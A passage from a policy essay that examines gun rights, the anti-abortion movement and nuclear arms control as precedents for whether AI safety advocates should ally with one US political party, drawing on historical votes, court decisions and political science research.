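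Geography and party sorting explain much more. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that most House members from cities and suburbs supported the assault weapons ban in 1994, while most from rural, western and southern districts opposed it. Both parties had many members from each kind of district. Over the next three decades Republicans won most of the rural and southern seats that Democrats had held, and Democrats gained in the suburbs, for reasons that included race, religion and education as well as guns. Support for a ban was 48 percentage points higher among House Democrats than among House Republicans in 1994, and 97 points higher in 2022.

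Sorting can't be the whole explanation, because not all rural voters oppose background checks, and polls have long found majority support for them. Republicans who break with gun owners risk losing a primary. The NRA spent $169,000 against Senator Richard Lugar of Indiana, who had voted for the 1994 ban, and he lost his 2012 primary. He also faced a broad revolt by Tea Party conservatives, so the money may not have decided the result. In 2022 Representative Chris Jacobs of New York ended his reelection campaign a week after saying he would support a new ban. He and Fitzpatrick were the only Republicans who later voted for it.

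Reactive opposition probably also played a part. After his amendment failed, Toomey said that some Republicans had not wanted to give President Obama something he wanted. In 2022, President Biden left most of the negotiating to senators.

The 2022 vote is also hard to reconcile with the idea that attacking a party's politicians makes them refuse to cooperate. In 2020, Everytown ran advertisements against the Republican senators Joni Ernst of Iowa and Thom Tillis of North Carolina. The ads played down guns. An analyst at the University of Virginia suggested this was because Everytown had apparently concluded that health care and energy would persuade more swing voters. Both senators won, and both voted for the 2022 law, which Tillis helped to negotiate. But only two of the 15 Republican senators who voted for it were up for reelection that year. The others may have been influenced more by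 not facing a primary soon than by anything gun control groups had done.

### What gun owners got from one loyal party

Gun owners gained most from Republicans' power to block laws and appoint judges. Congress passed no major gun control law between 1994 and 2022. Trump appointed three Supreme Court justices in his first term, and all three joined the 2022 decision in *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen*, which struck down New York's strict limits on who could carry a gun in public. Congress could not reverse the decision because it rested on the Constitution. The Court announced it on the day the Senate passed the Safer Communities Act, a modest gun control law. McConnell, who voted for the act, called the two events "complementary victories", according to Fortune (2022).

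But gun-rights advocates won some of their best federal laws while they still had Democratic allies. The bill protecting gunmakers from lawsuits passed in 2005 with the votes of 14 Democratic senators. In 2009 a Democratic Congress and President Obama let people carry guns in national parks. Republicans have since been less able to deliver new laws on their own. In 2017, when they controlled Congress and the presidency, the House passed a bill that would have made every state honor other states' concealed-carry permits, but the Senate never voted on it.

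The NRA's lack of Democratic allies also removed a restraint on Democrats. In *The Changing Electoral Dynamics of Guns*, Lacombe argues that they have little reason to appease an organization that will support their opponents anyway, and that many are now proud to get an F rating from it. As a result, gun owners in states such as Colorado and Virginia face stricter laws.

There are also signs of capture. The first Trump administration banned bump stocks, devices that make semiautomatic rifles fire almost as fast as machine guns, and the Supreme Court overturned the ban in 2024. In January 2026 a federal agent in Minneapolis killed Alex Pretti, a nurse who was legally carrying a gun, and Trump responded that "you can't have guns". The administration has continued to defend some federal gun laws in court. Brandon Combs, president of the Firearms Policy Coalition, a gun rights group, told Medill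 on the Hill (2026) that Trump had been better than Biden but asked whether that was "really the bar". Adam Winkler, a law professor at UCLA, considered gun owners' complaints minor compared with what Trump had done for them, and thought they would neither vote for a Democrat nor stay home if that helped elect one. If he is right, gun owners have done well from the alliance so far but would find it hard to punish their party if it began to treat them worse.

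### How AI differs from guns

Gun rights groups can offer a party committed voters. The political scientist Robert Spitzer estimates that guns are the most important issue for 15 million to 18 million Americans. For years most Americans wanted stricter gun laws but did not vote on the issue, so politicians had more to fear from the minority who did. Neither side of the AI debate has a comparable bloc of voters. The industry relies on money and access to oppose regulation, and few people think of themselves as AI users in the way that NRA members think of themselves as gun owners. Republicans may therefore find it easier to abandon the AI companies than to abandon gun owners, since they would lose donations but few votes.

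AI safety advocates should be careful with their own polling for the same reason. In a Gallup survey after the 2024 election, 56% of Americans wanted stricter laws on gun sales, but Congress did nothing. Lacombe thinks gun control became a stronger cause after Sandy Hook because new groups organized supporters who would act on their views, and he gives the groups some credit for the 2022 law; advertising money alone would not have achieved this.

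AI is also a newer issue and less tied to particular regions. Gun ownership was already concentrated in rural areas when the parties divided over gun control, while people in all kinds of places use AI and worry about it. Data centers could change this if they burden some districts and enrich others. The Constitution contains no right to develop AI comparable to the right to bear arms, although companies may argue that the First Amendment protects their models' output.

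Federal law generally sets a minimum for gun regulation and lets states go further, so gun control groups could keep winning in Democratic states after they lost in Congress. If Congress preempted state AI laws, AI safety advocates allied with Democrats would lose that option, and their alliance would achieve much less if it failed in Congress.

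## Abortion as a precedent

On June 24, 2022, the Supreme Court overruled *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that had made abortion a constitutional right. Anti-abortion groups had allied with the Republican Party largely to get this result, and Republican presidents had appointed all five justices who voted for it. This is the hardest case for advocates of strict nonpartisanship to answer, because the alliance succeeded even though most Americans did not want *Roe* overruled. However, it took nearly half a century, and the movement lost almost all its Democratic allies.

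### When both parties were divided

In September 1972, several hundred young opponents of abortion gathered on the Washington Mall and tore up copies of their birth certificates to protest that the law recognized human life as beginning at birth rather than conception. One speaker denounced the Vietnam War along with abortion. In *The Partisan Trajectory of the American Pro-Life Movement*, the historian Daniel Williams (2015) shows that many of the movement's founders were liberal Catholic Democrats who saw the fetus as another powerless minority in need of legal protection. Senator Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, defended "the right to be born" in 1971.

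Republicans were just as mixed. As governors, Ronald Reagan of California and Nelson Rockefeller of New York signed laws widening access to abortion, according to BreakPoint. Fewer than 40% of the delegates at the 1976 Republican convention considered themselves pro-life.

Kennedy had changed sides by 1975, when he fought to keep Medicaid coverage of abortion and opposed a constitutional amendment against it. Williams gives two reasons why Democrats like Kennedy left the anti-abortion movement. Feminists persuaded the national party to treat abortion as a matter of women's equality, and after *Roe* the Supreme Court backed the woman's right but not the fetus's. Many liberal politicians had therefore left the movement before it allied with the Republicans.

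### Did leaders or voters move first?

In *Abortion*, the political scientist Greg Adams (1997) traced how the parties separated over abortion. He measured politicians' positions with 176 House and Senate votes from 1973 to 1994, and the public's with the General Social Survey. Between 1972 and 1994, the survey asked roughly 30,000 people whether abortion should be legal in each of six situations, such as rape or poverty.

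Until 1979, Republican senators split over abortion in about the same proportion as House Democrats. The parties then moved apart. By 1994, Democrats in Congress cast more than 80% of their abortion votes for abortion rights, and Republicans cast about the same share against.

Voters followed roughly a decade later. Republican voters were on average more supportive of abortion rights than Democratic voters until the late 1980s, when this reversed. The table shows how many percentage points more people identified as Democrats than as Republicans at each end of Adams's scale. The survey did not run in 1992, and Adams interpolated missing years.

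| Year | Democratic lead among opponents of abortion | Democratic lead among supporters of abortion rights |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 35 | 14 |
| 1980 | 16 | 14 |
| 1984 | 17 | 9 |
| 1988 | −3 | 17 |
| 1992 | −18 | 16 |

Nearly all the movement came from opponents of abortion leaving the Democrats. Americans' overall opinion of abortion barely changed over these two decades, so Adams thinks people mostly changed parties to fit their views rather than the reverse.

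Adams concludes that politicians moved first. Democrats in Congress became more supportive of abortion rights, though following their own voters would have made them less so. Very few members switched sides, and the change came from new members replacing old ones. Adams suggests that this could happen even if candidates who agreed with their party's activists had only a slightly better chance of winning, because that advantage would compound over hundreds of seats and many elections. He cites interviews with Republican officials and pollsters who said that anti-abortion groups had mobilized in primaries against Republican Senate candidates who supported abortion rights.

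Adams had only about twenty yearly observations and no survey that followed the same people for long enough, so he could not prove that politicians caused the change among voters. O'Brian (2019), in *Before Reagan*, disputes that they did. He found that by 1970, ordinary voters who opposed abortion tended to be conservative on civil rights, Vietnam and feminism, and that by 1972 they were more likely to vote Republican for president. He argues that Republicans who had recruited racial conservatives and military hawks had an incentive to oppose abortion once the issue became prominent.

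Adams's own figures fit this for 1972, when opponents of abortion favored Richard Nixon by 19 points and supporters of abortion rights favored him by 17. But in 1976 opponents favored the Democrat, Jimmy Carter, by 23 points, and supporters favored him by 9. Abortion may have been an issue that could easily divide voters by party but had not yet done so.

The dispute matters for AI safety advocates because it affects how much their choices count. If O'Brian is right, a movement whose supporters already lean one way on other issues will drift toward a party whatever its leaders decide. Opinions on AI do not yet line up with the rest of politics, so politicians and activists may have more influence over which party takes which side.

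### From a platform promise to five justices

In their 1976 platform, Republicans promised a constitutional amendment against abortion. Party leaders considered the promise a temporary way to attract Catholic Democrats. Social conservatives then used it to recruit voters and push out many of the Republicans who had adopted it.

Some people in the anti-abortion movement tried to avoid allying with a party. According to Church Life Journal's *Catholics and the Rise and Fall of a Consistent Life Ethic*, political entanglements during the 1976 presidential race had threatened to damage the Catholic bishops' influence. By 1980 some bishops were willing to distance themselves from anti-abortion groups to avoid aligning with the Republicans. They wanted the church to give as much priority to poverty as to abortion, which would have put them at odds with both parties. Human Life Review's *Campaign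 Finance and the Right to Life* says that most leading anti-abortion groups allied with the Republicans once that was the only party endorsing the amendment.

Republicans could not deliver a constitutional amendment to overturn *Roe*. An amendment needs two-thirds of each chamber of Congress and three-quarters of the states, and a 1983 attempt got 49 votes in the Senate, 18 short. Anti-abortion groups turned to the courts, where they needed only five justices. They defended state restrictions that would weaken *Roe* gradually and told their supporters to think about the Supreme Court when voting for president.

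The next obstacle was the party's own caution. *Abortion Politics and the Rise of Movement Jurists*, by the law professors Tsai and Ziegler (2024), describes how Reagan nominated Robert Bork, an outspoken critic of *Roe*, in 1987. The Democratic Senate rejected him 58 to 42. Reagan then chose Anthony Kennedy, who seemed moderate, and the Senate confirmed him unanimously. Many activists were content because they thought a quiet conservative might vote the same way as Bork and be easier to confirm.

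In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* in 1992, the Court kept the core of *Roe* by five votes to four. Republican presidents had appointed all five justices in the majority, while the Court's only Democratic appointee voted to overturn *Roe*. After sixteen years of alliance with the Republican Party, the anti-abortion movement had helped elect presidents who appointed some of the justices who upheld it.

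Activists responded by demanding more from the party. They took Justice Clarence Thomas as their model because he had denounced *Roe* before joining the Court and had responded defiantly to accusations of sexual harassment at his confirmation hearings. Tsai and Ziegler call the quality they wanted "imperviousness to backlash". Activists also built influence inside the Federalist Society, a network of conservative lawyers that had at first played down abortion as divisive. In 2005, when President George W. Bush nominated his loyal adviser Harriet Miers, anti-abortion activists and other conservatives protested until she withdrew. Bush replaced her with Samuel Alito, who later wrote the *Dobbs* decision.

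In Fresh Air's *Why overturning Roe isn't the final goal of the anti-abortion movement*, Mary Ziegler explains that after *Casey* some anti-abortion leaders also wanted to raise more money for Republican candidates to gain a say in whom the party put on the Court. Their lawyers fought limits on campaign spending and worked on *Citizens United*, the case that led to today's super PACs. Ziegler argues that outside money weakened the Republican leadership, which had once been able to outspend populists, and so helped make room for Donald Trump.

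Many anti-abortion leaders opposed Trump in the 2016 primaries because he had once supported abortion rights. But Ziegler told Becker (2022) that activists came to see his weaknesses as an advantage, because a president with low approval ratings and few allies in Washington would depend on them. Popular Republicans, by contrast, had kept their promises only when it suited them. Trump promised to appoint justices who would overturn *Roe*, and he appointed three justices in four years.

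By then Trump didn't need Democratic votes to confirm justices. Senate Republicans had refused to consider President Obama's last nominee in 2016, and in 2017 they ended the filibuster for Supreme Court appointments. The Senate confirmed Amy Coney Barrett by 52 votes to 48 in October 2020, with no Democratic votes. She and Trump's other two appointees cast three of the five votes to overrule *Roe*, 49 years after the decision and 46 years after the platform promise.

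The reversal of *Roe* still probably depended on a close election. Trump won in 2016 by fewer than 80,000 votes across Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and if he had lost, a Democratic president would probably have given the Court a majority for *Roe*. *To Recover Bipartisan Appeal, Pro-Life Movement Will Need to Rethink Judicial Strategy* (Williams, 2018), written four years before *Dobbs*, concluded that the strategy had failed at its main goal and deepened a partisan divide that hurt the movement. A Sentience Institute study of the movement, which looks for lessons for farmed animal advocates, likewise began with its author's belief that opponents of abortion had mostly failed.

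### What the movement gave up

The movement's early program went well beyond banning abortion. In 1971 the Minnesota group called for medical care, financial help and homes for unmarried mothers, along with "effective welfare programs". Catholic activists at first tried to support Reagan on abortion without endorsing the rest of his platform, including his nuclear buildup and cuts to social spending, but this did not last. Conservative evangelicals, who had mostly stayed out of the movement before the late 1970s, joined in large numbers and presented abortion as a symptom of moral decline. By the end of the century, Williams writes, the National Right to Life Committee had abandoned most of its earlier concern with poverty and war.

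The movement also gave up its influence over Democrats. In 1992 the committee still gave favorable ratings to more than a third of House Democrats. According to Williams, it lost most of them by treating votes on Republican judicial nominees as a test of loyalty, since even Democrats who opposed abortion did not want a conservative Court. As a result, the movement had no lobbying influence when Democrats governed.

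The 2010 health law shows how much influence anti-abortion Democrats once had. In November 2009, 64 House Democrats joined Republicans to add an amendment by Bart Stupak, a Michigan Democrat, that barred federal subsidies for insurance plans covering most abortions. The Senate's weaker version let insurers cover abortion if customers paid for that coverage separately. House leaders needed votes from Stupak's group to pass it, so President Obama promised an executive order confirming that federal money would not pay for abortions, with narrow exceptions. Stupak and several allies then voted for the bill, which passed 219 to 212.

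The Susan B. Anthony List, a group that had backed anti-abortion candidates of both parties, considered this a betrayal. It argued that an executive order could not fix the law and that a later president could revoke the order. It withdrew an award it had been about to give Stupak, who soon announced his retirement, and campaigned against Democrats who had voted for the law. One of them, Steve Driehaus of Ohio, had opposed abortion throughout his time in Congress. He lost to a Republican that November.

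The List was right that an executive order is a weak guarantee. But the Democrats it attacked had won a concession that no Republican could have, because only members of the majority could threaten to defeat their party's bill. Many of them held conservative districts and might have lost in 2010 anyway, when their party lost 63 House seats. Abortion rights groups also drove out Democrats who opposed abortion, and helped defeat Representative Dan Lipinski of Illinois in a 2020 primary. When the House voted in 2021 to protect abortion nationwide, only one Democrat, Henry Cuellar of Texas, voted no.

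### After the victory

*Dobbs* let each state decide, and about a dozen now ban abortion in nearly all circumstances. The number of abortions nationwide has not fallen, partly because women travel to other states or get pills by mail. Williams predicted in 2018 that overturning *Roe* would have a limited effect, because states such as New York and California would keep abortion legal.

When voters decide directly, the anti-abortion movement usually loses. Since June 2022, the abortion rights side has won 17 of 21 statewide contests, counting Nevada's two votes separately. Its first three defeats came in 2024, according to ABC News' *Abortion rights amendment's passage triggers new legal battle in Missouri*. In Florida, one of the three, most voters supported abortion rights, but the measure fell short of the 60% the state requires, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Conservatives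 swept the election. How did abortion measures do at the ballot?* (2024).

Four states voted on abortion in November 2026. The Rio Times' *Voters Back Abortion Rights, Veto Trump Map* (2026) reports that, in unofficial results, about 62% of Virginia voters supported a right to reproductive freedom in the state constitution and 63% of Nevada voters supported abortion rights in theirs. Missouri rejected an amendment that would have restored limits on most abortions. In Idaho, about 56% voted against creating a right to abortion, so the state's ban remains. But Texas and several other states with bans do not let citizens put such questions on the ballot.

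Republicans noticed the defeats. Ziegler (2023), in *The Antiabortion Movement Could Tank the GOP*, described a party unsure whether to stand by a cause that might make it very unpopular. In 2024 Trump said that states should decide, and his party's platform dropped its decades-old call for a constitutional amendment and its support for a national ban after 20 weeks of pregnancy. In the new platform, the party said states were free to protect life under the Fourteenth Amendment, opposed late abortions and supported access to birth control and fertility treatment.

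This is a good test of capture, in which a party neglects a group that has no other party to turn to. In 2005 anti-abortion activists helped force a Republican president to replace his nominee. In 2010 the Susan B. Anthony List campaigned to defeat Democrats for accepting a compromise. In 2024 the same organization, by then called SBA Pro-Life America, praised the platform's mention of the Fourteenth Amendment and kept campaigning for Republicans. It could hardly threaten to leave the party, since Democrats were promising to restore *Roe*.

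The Republican Party still gives the anti-abortion movement some of what it wants. In 2025 congressional Republicans cut off Medicaid payments for a year to Planned Parenthood, the largest abortion provider. But that September the Trump administration approved another generic version of the main abortion pill, and in January 2026 Trump asked House Republicans to be "flexible" about the ban on federal funding for most abortions. *3 Out of 4 States With Abortion on Ballot Vote to Increase* (2026), an article in the left-leaning New Republic, reports that Republicans have been trying to drop the "pro-life" label. The movement now looks much more like a captured group than it did before the party delivered the Supreme Court majority it had promised.

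### The other side's dependence on Democrats

Abortion rights groups did not choose to be left with allies in only one party. In the late 1980s Lee Atwater, the chairman of the Republican National Committee, called his party a "big tent" and encouraged Republicans for Choice. Anti-abortion activists gradually weakened this wing of the party in primaries. Planned Parenthood was still honoring a Republican senator, Susan Collins of Maine, in 2017, but it endorsed her opponent in 2020, after she had voted to confirm Brett Kavanaugh, who later voted to overrule *Roe*.

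Democrats have been useful allies but have not given the abortion rights movement what it most wanted from Congress. They controlled the presidency and both chambers for two years under each of Clinton, Obama and Biden, but never passed a law to protect abortion if *Roe* fell. Obama said in 2009 that such a law was not his highest legislative priority. The next year his party accepted Stupak's terms to save the health bill, and abortion rights groups had no realistic way to punish it. In May 2022, after a draft of *Dobbs* had leaked, a bill to protect abortion nationwide failed in the Senate by 49 to 51. Joe Manchin was the only Democrat to vote no, and even with his vote the bill would have been ten short of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster.

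Abortion-rights groups also made mistakes. Ziegler told Fresh Air that they became a professional political machine while their grassroots weakened, and that they did too little to include people of color. They challenged nearly every state restriction in court but did not get their supporters to care about judges when voting. She thinks their clearest mistake was underestimating their opponents.

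Abortion rights groups have done best since 2022 where voters could support abortion rights without supporting Democrats. In 2024 Missouri approved an abortion rights amendment while Trump carried the state by 18 points. The nonpartisan method has limits, because advocates must still defend what they win. Missouri's Republican legislators put the question back on the ballot two years later, and abortion rights groups had to win it again. In Democratic states, by contrast, friendly legislatures have passed laws to protect doctors who treat patients from states with bans.

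### A rule that changes with the president

The Mexico City policy is the clearest example of a gain that disappears when the other party takes office. It bars US aid to foreign groups that perform or promote abortion as a method of family planning, even if they pay for that work with other money. Reagan's administration announced it at a United Nations conference in Mexico City, and presidents have since switched it on and off:

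| Date | President | Action |
|---|---|---|
| August 1984 | Reagan (Republican) | Announced the policy |
| January 22, 1993 | Clinton (Democrat) | Ended it |
| January 22, 2001 | George W. Bush (Republican) | Restored it |
| January 23, 2009 | Obama (Democrat) | Ended it |
| January 23, 2017 | Trump (Republican) | Restored it, and soon extended it from family planning to most global health aid |
| January 28, 2021 | Biden (Democrat) | Ended it |
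| January 24, 2025 | Trump (Republican) | Restored it |

Since 1993, every new president from the other party has reversed the Mexico City policy within eight days of taking office. Congress wrote a version into law only once, for one year, as part of a 1999 deal with Clinton. The policy has been in force for about 22 of the 42 years since Reagan announced it. In January 2026 the Trump administration extended it to most other nonmilitary foreign aid, and a Democratic successor will almost certainly revoke it.

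The Hyde Amendment, which bans federal funding for abortion in the United States, has had the opposite history. It has survived every change of government for fifty years, even though Congress has to renew it in spending bills every year. A Democratic Congress first passed it in 1976, before the anti-abortion movement's alliance with Republicans was established, and for decades enough Democrats supported it to keep it in place. When House Democrats left it out of their spending bills in 2021, they could not get that change through an evenly divided Senate.

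A president can change one of the two rules alone, but the other, Hyde, is part of bills that usually need votes from both parties. The movement got Hyde into those bills only because it had supporters on both sides. Its oldest federal victory is therefore evidence for nonpartisanship. So is the 2003 ban on a procedure that opponents called partial-birth abortion, which passed the Senate with 17 Democratic votes. But the partisan alliance mattered there too, because the Supreme Court upheld the ban by one vote in 2007, after Alito had replaced a justice who had voted to strike down a similar state law.

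### How far the lesson applies to AI

The anti-abortion movement could lose for 46 years and still succeed because its goal in 2022 was the same as in 1976. AI safety advocates who expect dangerous systems by the early 2030s have time for perhaps two presidential elections. In 1984, eight years into its alliance with the Republican Party, the anti-abortion movement had won the Mexico City policy but failed to pass a constitutional amendment.

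Abortion opponents won through the courts because a court ruling, Roe v. Wade, had blocked state bans. Once five justices overturned it, states that had already written bans could enforce them within weeks. AI safety advocates mostly need legislatures and agencies, because a court can uphold a law that requires companies to test their models but can't write the tests or pay the inspectors. An allied party with a bare majority can do much less in legislatures and agencies than it can with a Supreme Court vacancy.

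Judges could still block the laws that advocates win. Companies may argue that state AI laws violate the First Amendment or that a federal law overrides them. An allied party might eventually appoint judges who would reject those arguments, but neither party now chooses judges for their views on AI. Advocates who pressed a party to do so would also be taking sides on abortion, guns and the other issues those judges decide.

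Opponents of abortion also needed judges who could ignore public opinion, because most Americans wanted abortion to stay legal. Majorities of both parties already favor testing AI, so safety advocates have more to gain from asking voters directly. About half the states let citizens put laws on the ballot, and the statewide measures of November 2026 already included some on data centers and AI, according to KJZZ's *Where voters stand on state ballot measures, from abortion to LGBTQ rights* (2026). A Republican can vote for a safety law on the ballot without helping a Democrat, although AI companies could spend heavily against it.

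That opportunity may not last. Congress began to divide along party lines over abortion in 1979, and Republican and Democratic voters switched positions about a decade later. If AI follows the same course after the 2026 split, Republican voters would remain persuadable into the 2030s, but the party would meanwhile be gradually replacing its sympathetic members through primaries.

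## Nuclear arms control as a precedent

Unlike opponents of abortion, who needed five Supreme Court justices, opponents of nuclear weapons have needed agreements with a rival country. A treaty requires the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, and neither party has held that many seats since the 1960s. The history of the movement against nuclear weapons shows what a mass movement gains by moving toward one party, and which politicians can deliver an agreement that needs votes from both.

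### A freeze for Middle America

In April 1980, Randall Forsberg, a defense researcher, and three peace groups published a "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race". It asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Peace groups had been asking the United States to stop on its own. Forsberg told them that most Americans would agree with them if they asked both countries to stop.

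Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* describes the four-year plan she helped write. The campaign would first win over peace organizations, then other interest groups and then the wider public, before entering electoral politics. The campaign put its headquarters in St. Louis, far from the established peace groups of the East Coast.

In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings backed a nuclear freeze, and in June nearly a million people demonstrated in New York. That fall, ten states voted on the freeze, and all but Arizona approved it. California approved it with 52% of the vote, according to a tally in White House files at the Reagan Library (1983), although President Reagan had spoken against it there. On the same day, Californians elected a Republican governor and senator. Polls in 1983 found average support of 72% for the freeze.

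### The freeze in Congress

Senators Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican, announced a nuclear freeze resolution in March 1982. The White House responded by helping to draft a rival resolution, sponsored by the Democrat Henry Jackson and the Republican John Warner, which had 61 sponsors in the Senate. Time's *Congress and the White House agonize over arms control* reported that the rival resolution also used the word "freeze", but put no limits on new weapons until the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to reduce their arsenals to equal levels. Both resolutions had a lead sponsor from each party, so voters could learn little about what either would do from seeing a Republican among its sponsors.

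The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a nuclear freeze resolution in June 1982 by 26 votes to 9. Seven Republicans voted for it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *House panel, bucking Reagan, backs A-freeze*. In August, the full House replaced it with language close to Reagan's position, as the Congressional Research Service (1982) explains. The vote was 204 to 202.

Democrats gained 26 House seats that November and tried again to pass the freeze. This time only four Republicans on the committee voted yes (Time's *Old resolutions never die, they just get amended*). On May 4, 1983, the House passed the freeze by 278 to 149, with 218 Democrats and 60 Republicans in favor.

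By then, opponents had changed much of the resolution. It was not binding, and a late amendment would have canceled any freeze not followed by arms reductions within a set time, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts*. Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83* shows that the United States could keep modernizing and deploying weapons until it and the Soviet Union ratified an agreement. Time's *A freeze vote that wasn't* reported that both sides claimed victory.

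Twenty days later, the same House voted 239 to 186 to release money for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. In December 1982, Congress had held up money for producing the missile, and *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan* (Cockburn and Ridgeway, 1983) credited the freeze movement with the holdup. In October 1983, the Republican-controlled Senate set aside Kennedy's freeze amendment by 58 to 40 (Voteview's *Key Vote 98th Congress > Senate > Vote 317*).

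### What the Democrats did with it

All the major candidates for the Democratic presidential nomination in 1984 backed the freeze, and the party put it in its platform. Activists had set up a political action committee, Freeze Voter, to help candidates who supported it. Reagan won 49 states and 59% of the vote. If voters' opinions were close to those in the 1983 polls, at least three in ten voters supported the freeze but voted for Reagan. The freeze campaign shrank as the news media lost interest, and in 1987 it merged with an older disarmament group.

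In *Institutionalizing Dissent*, the political scientist David Meyer (1993) uses the freeze to argue that American institutions handle dissident movements much as James Madison intended, by drawing dissent into ordinary politics, where it is easier to control. Activists get hearings, resolutions and roles in campaigns, but they have to moderate their demands to use them. The votes of May 1983 fit this account well, because a member of Congress could please the movement by supporting a symbolic resolution and then vote to fund the MX missile.

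The movement might have declined even without the Democrats' involvement. In *Protest Cycles and Political Process*, Meyer attributes the rise and fall of peace movements to the political conditions around them. Fear of nuclear war had grown with Reagan's arms buildup and his officials' talk of winning such a war, and it would probably have faded once he began to sound more conciliatory.

Wittner thinks the movement largely succeeded because it changed Reagan. In April 1982, a month after Kennedy and Hatfield's announcement, Reagan began saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In the fall of 1983, he told his secretary of state, George Shultz, that if arms control remained an issue, he might propose to the Soviet leader that they eliminate all nuclear weapons. Wittner also says that Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, met Western disarmament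 campaigners and took some of their advice.

But Reagan had other reasons to negotiate. According to History News Network, he committed to arms talks in May 1981, when the freeze campaign was still small, after pressure from West Germany and other allies. His first major agreement came in 1987, when the campaign was in decline and Gorbachev was offering concessions. At a Wilson Center event, Stan Riveles, a retired arms control negotiator, broadly accepted Wittner's argument but disagreed with him on important points.

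Meyer and Wittner could both be right. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, told Wittner that the White House had seen the freeze as potentially "a serious partisan political threat" in 1984. The freeze could be a partisan threat only if the Democrats were willing to use it. They may therefore have weakened the movement's proposal while giving Reagan a reason to take up part of its cause. Meyer has since credited antinuclear movements with helping to restrain nuclear testing, spending and some weapons systems.

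The movement got closest to its original demand through a law with sponsors from both parties. In 1992, Hatfield and the Democrats James Exon and George Mitchell won a temporary halt to nuclear testing by attaching it to a spending bill that also paid for a giant physics project in Texas. President George H. W. Bush wanted the project in an election year, and he signed the bill. The United States carried out no nuclear test explosions in the next three decades.

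### Four Senate votes

*The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) compiles the votes on major arms control treaties with Moscow. All nine agreements that Republican presidents signed eventually won approval, compared with four of the six that Democrats signed. The table shows three of these treaties and one domestic program. The percentages are shares of those who voted, and the New START figures count two independents as Democrats.

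| Measure | President | Senate vote | Democrats in favor | Republicans in favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty, May 1988 | Reagan (Republican) | 93–5 | 98% | 91% |
| Nunn–Lugar program, November 1991 | George H. W. Bush (Republican) | 86–8 | Most | Most |
| Test Ban Treaty, October 1999 | Clinton (Democrat) | 48–51 | 100% | 7% |
| New START, December 2010 | Obama (Democrat) | 71–26 | 100% | 33% |

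The INF Treaty eliminated American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. Some conservatives compared Reagan to Neville Chamberlain for signing it, but only four Republican senators voted against it.

The Nunn–Lugar program paid to secure and destroy Soviet nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union collapsed. A larger aid plan by two Democrats, Senator Sam Nunn and Representative Les Aspin, had just failed because members of Congress feared voters would object to foreign aid. Nunn then joined the Republican Richard Lugar, and they presented a smaller plan as a cheap way to get rid of weapons aimed at Americans. The law provided up to $400 million for the first year. The program lasted more than two decades in Russia, through several changes of government in Washington, and helped to deactivate more than 7,600 warheads.

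The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty would have prohibited all nuclear explosions. Democrats spent the summer of 1999 demanding that the Republican Senate consider it, before they had the Republican votes they needed. Meanwhile, Jon Kyl of Arizona and other Republican opponents quietly lined up enough votes to defeat it. Trent Lott, the majority leader, then offered a vote at less than two weeks' notice. Sixty-two senators from both parties asked to postpone the vote, but a few conservatives refused, and only four Republicans supported the treaty. Bower (2008) notes that people considered the treaty's rejection the worst foreign policy defeat of Clinton's presidency.

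### Why doves pay more

According to an old saying, only Nixon could go to China, because nobody could accuse such a firm anti-communist of being soft on communism. Kreps and colleagues argue that a dove, a politician inclined to cut military spending, could have gone too but would have had to give up more. They call the difference the ratification premium.

Their mathematical model has three main actors. A president proposes a treaty, and a pivotal senator casts the deciding vote without knowing whether the other country will keep its word. The third actor is an endorser, a senator who specializes in defense and knows as much as the president does. Each of them values an outcome by this formula:

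value = (1 − m) + g × m ÷ (m + f)

Here m is the share of resources the country spends on its military, f is the rival's share, and g measures how much the politician cares about international strength compared with spending at home. Hawks have a high g and doves a low one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the country spends 15% and its rival 10%. A treaty would reduce these to 12% and 5%, but the rival might cheat and stay at 10%.

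| Politician | No treaty | Treaty, and the rival complies | Treaty, and the rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk (g = 0.9) | 1.39 | 1.52 | 1.37 |
| Dove (g = 0.4) | 1.09 | 1.16 | 1.10 |

A hawkish president wants the treaty only if the rival complies, so a hawk's signature is evidence to the pivotal senator that the treaty is safe. A dovish president slightly prefers the treaty to no treaty even if the rival cheats, because the treaty saves money, so a dove's signature is much weaker evidence.

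A dovish president can solve this problem by winning the endorsement of a hawk whom other senators trust. The hawk can ask for something in return, usually more military spending in areas the treaty does not cover. The endorsement remains credible even if everyone knows about this concession, because the hawk would demand much more to support an unsafe treaty.

In the model, opposition senators also benefit from denying the president a victory, as Lee's research on Congress would suggest. This has the same effect as making them more hawkish. As polarization grows, Democratic presidents therefore have to give up more to get treaties ratified, and it is hard to tell from the votes how much of the resistance is sincere.

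Kreps and colleagues test the argument on two pairs of treaties. In 1972, Richard Nixon won approval for the first strategic arms agreements (SALT I), with only two senators opposed. He promised the military new submarines and bombers, but his adviser Henry Kissinger later said the administration was "determined to do" this anyway.

Jimmy Carter had to bargain harder for SALT II in 1979. Nunn wanted defense spending to grow by 4% to 5% a year after inflation, while Carter had asked for 3%. Carter moved to about 4% that December, but the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan two weeks later and he gave up on ratification.

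No senator voted against George W. Bush's 2002 treaty with Russia, although John Kerry, a Democrat, called it flimsy and wanted stronger checks on compliance. Obama's similar New START treaty met far more resistance.

Two pairs of treaties cannot prove the theory, and conditions differed within each pair. Relations with Russia were worse in 2010 than in 2002, partly because Russia had invaded Georgia in 2008. The theory is also hard to disprove, because if a dove's treaty fails, as the test ban did, one can always say that senators demanded too much in return for their votes. It explains how Democrats get treaties approved better than it predicts which ones will pass.

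### The price of New START

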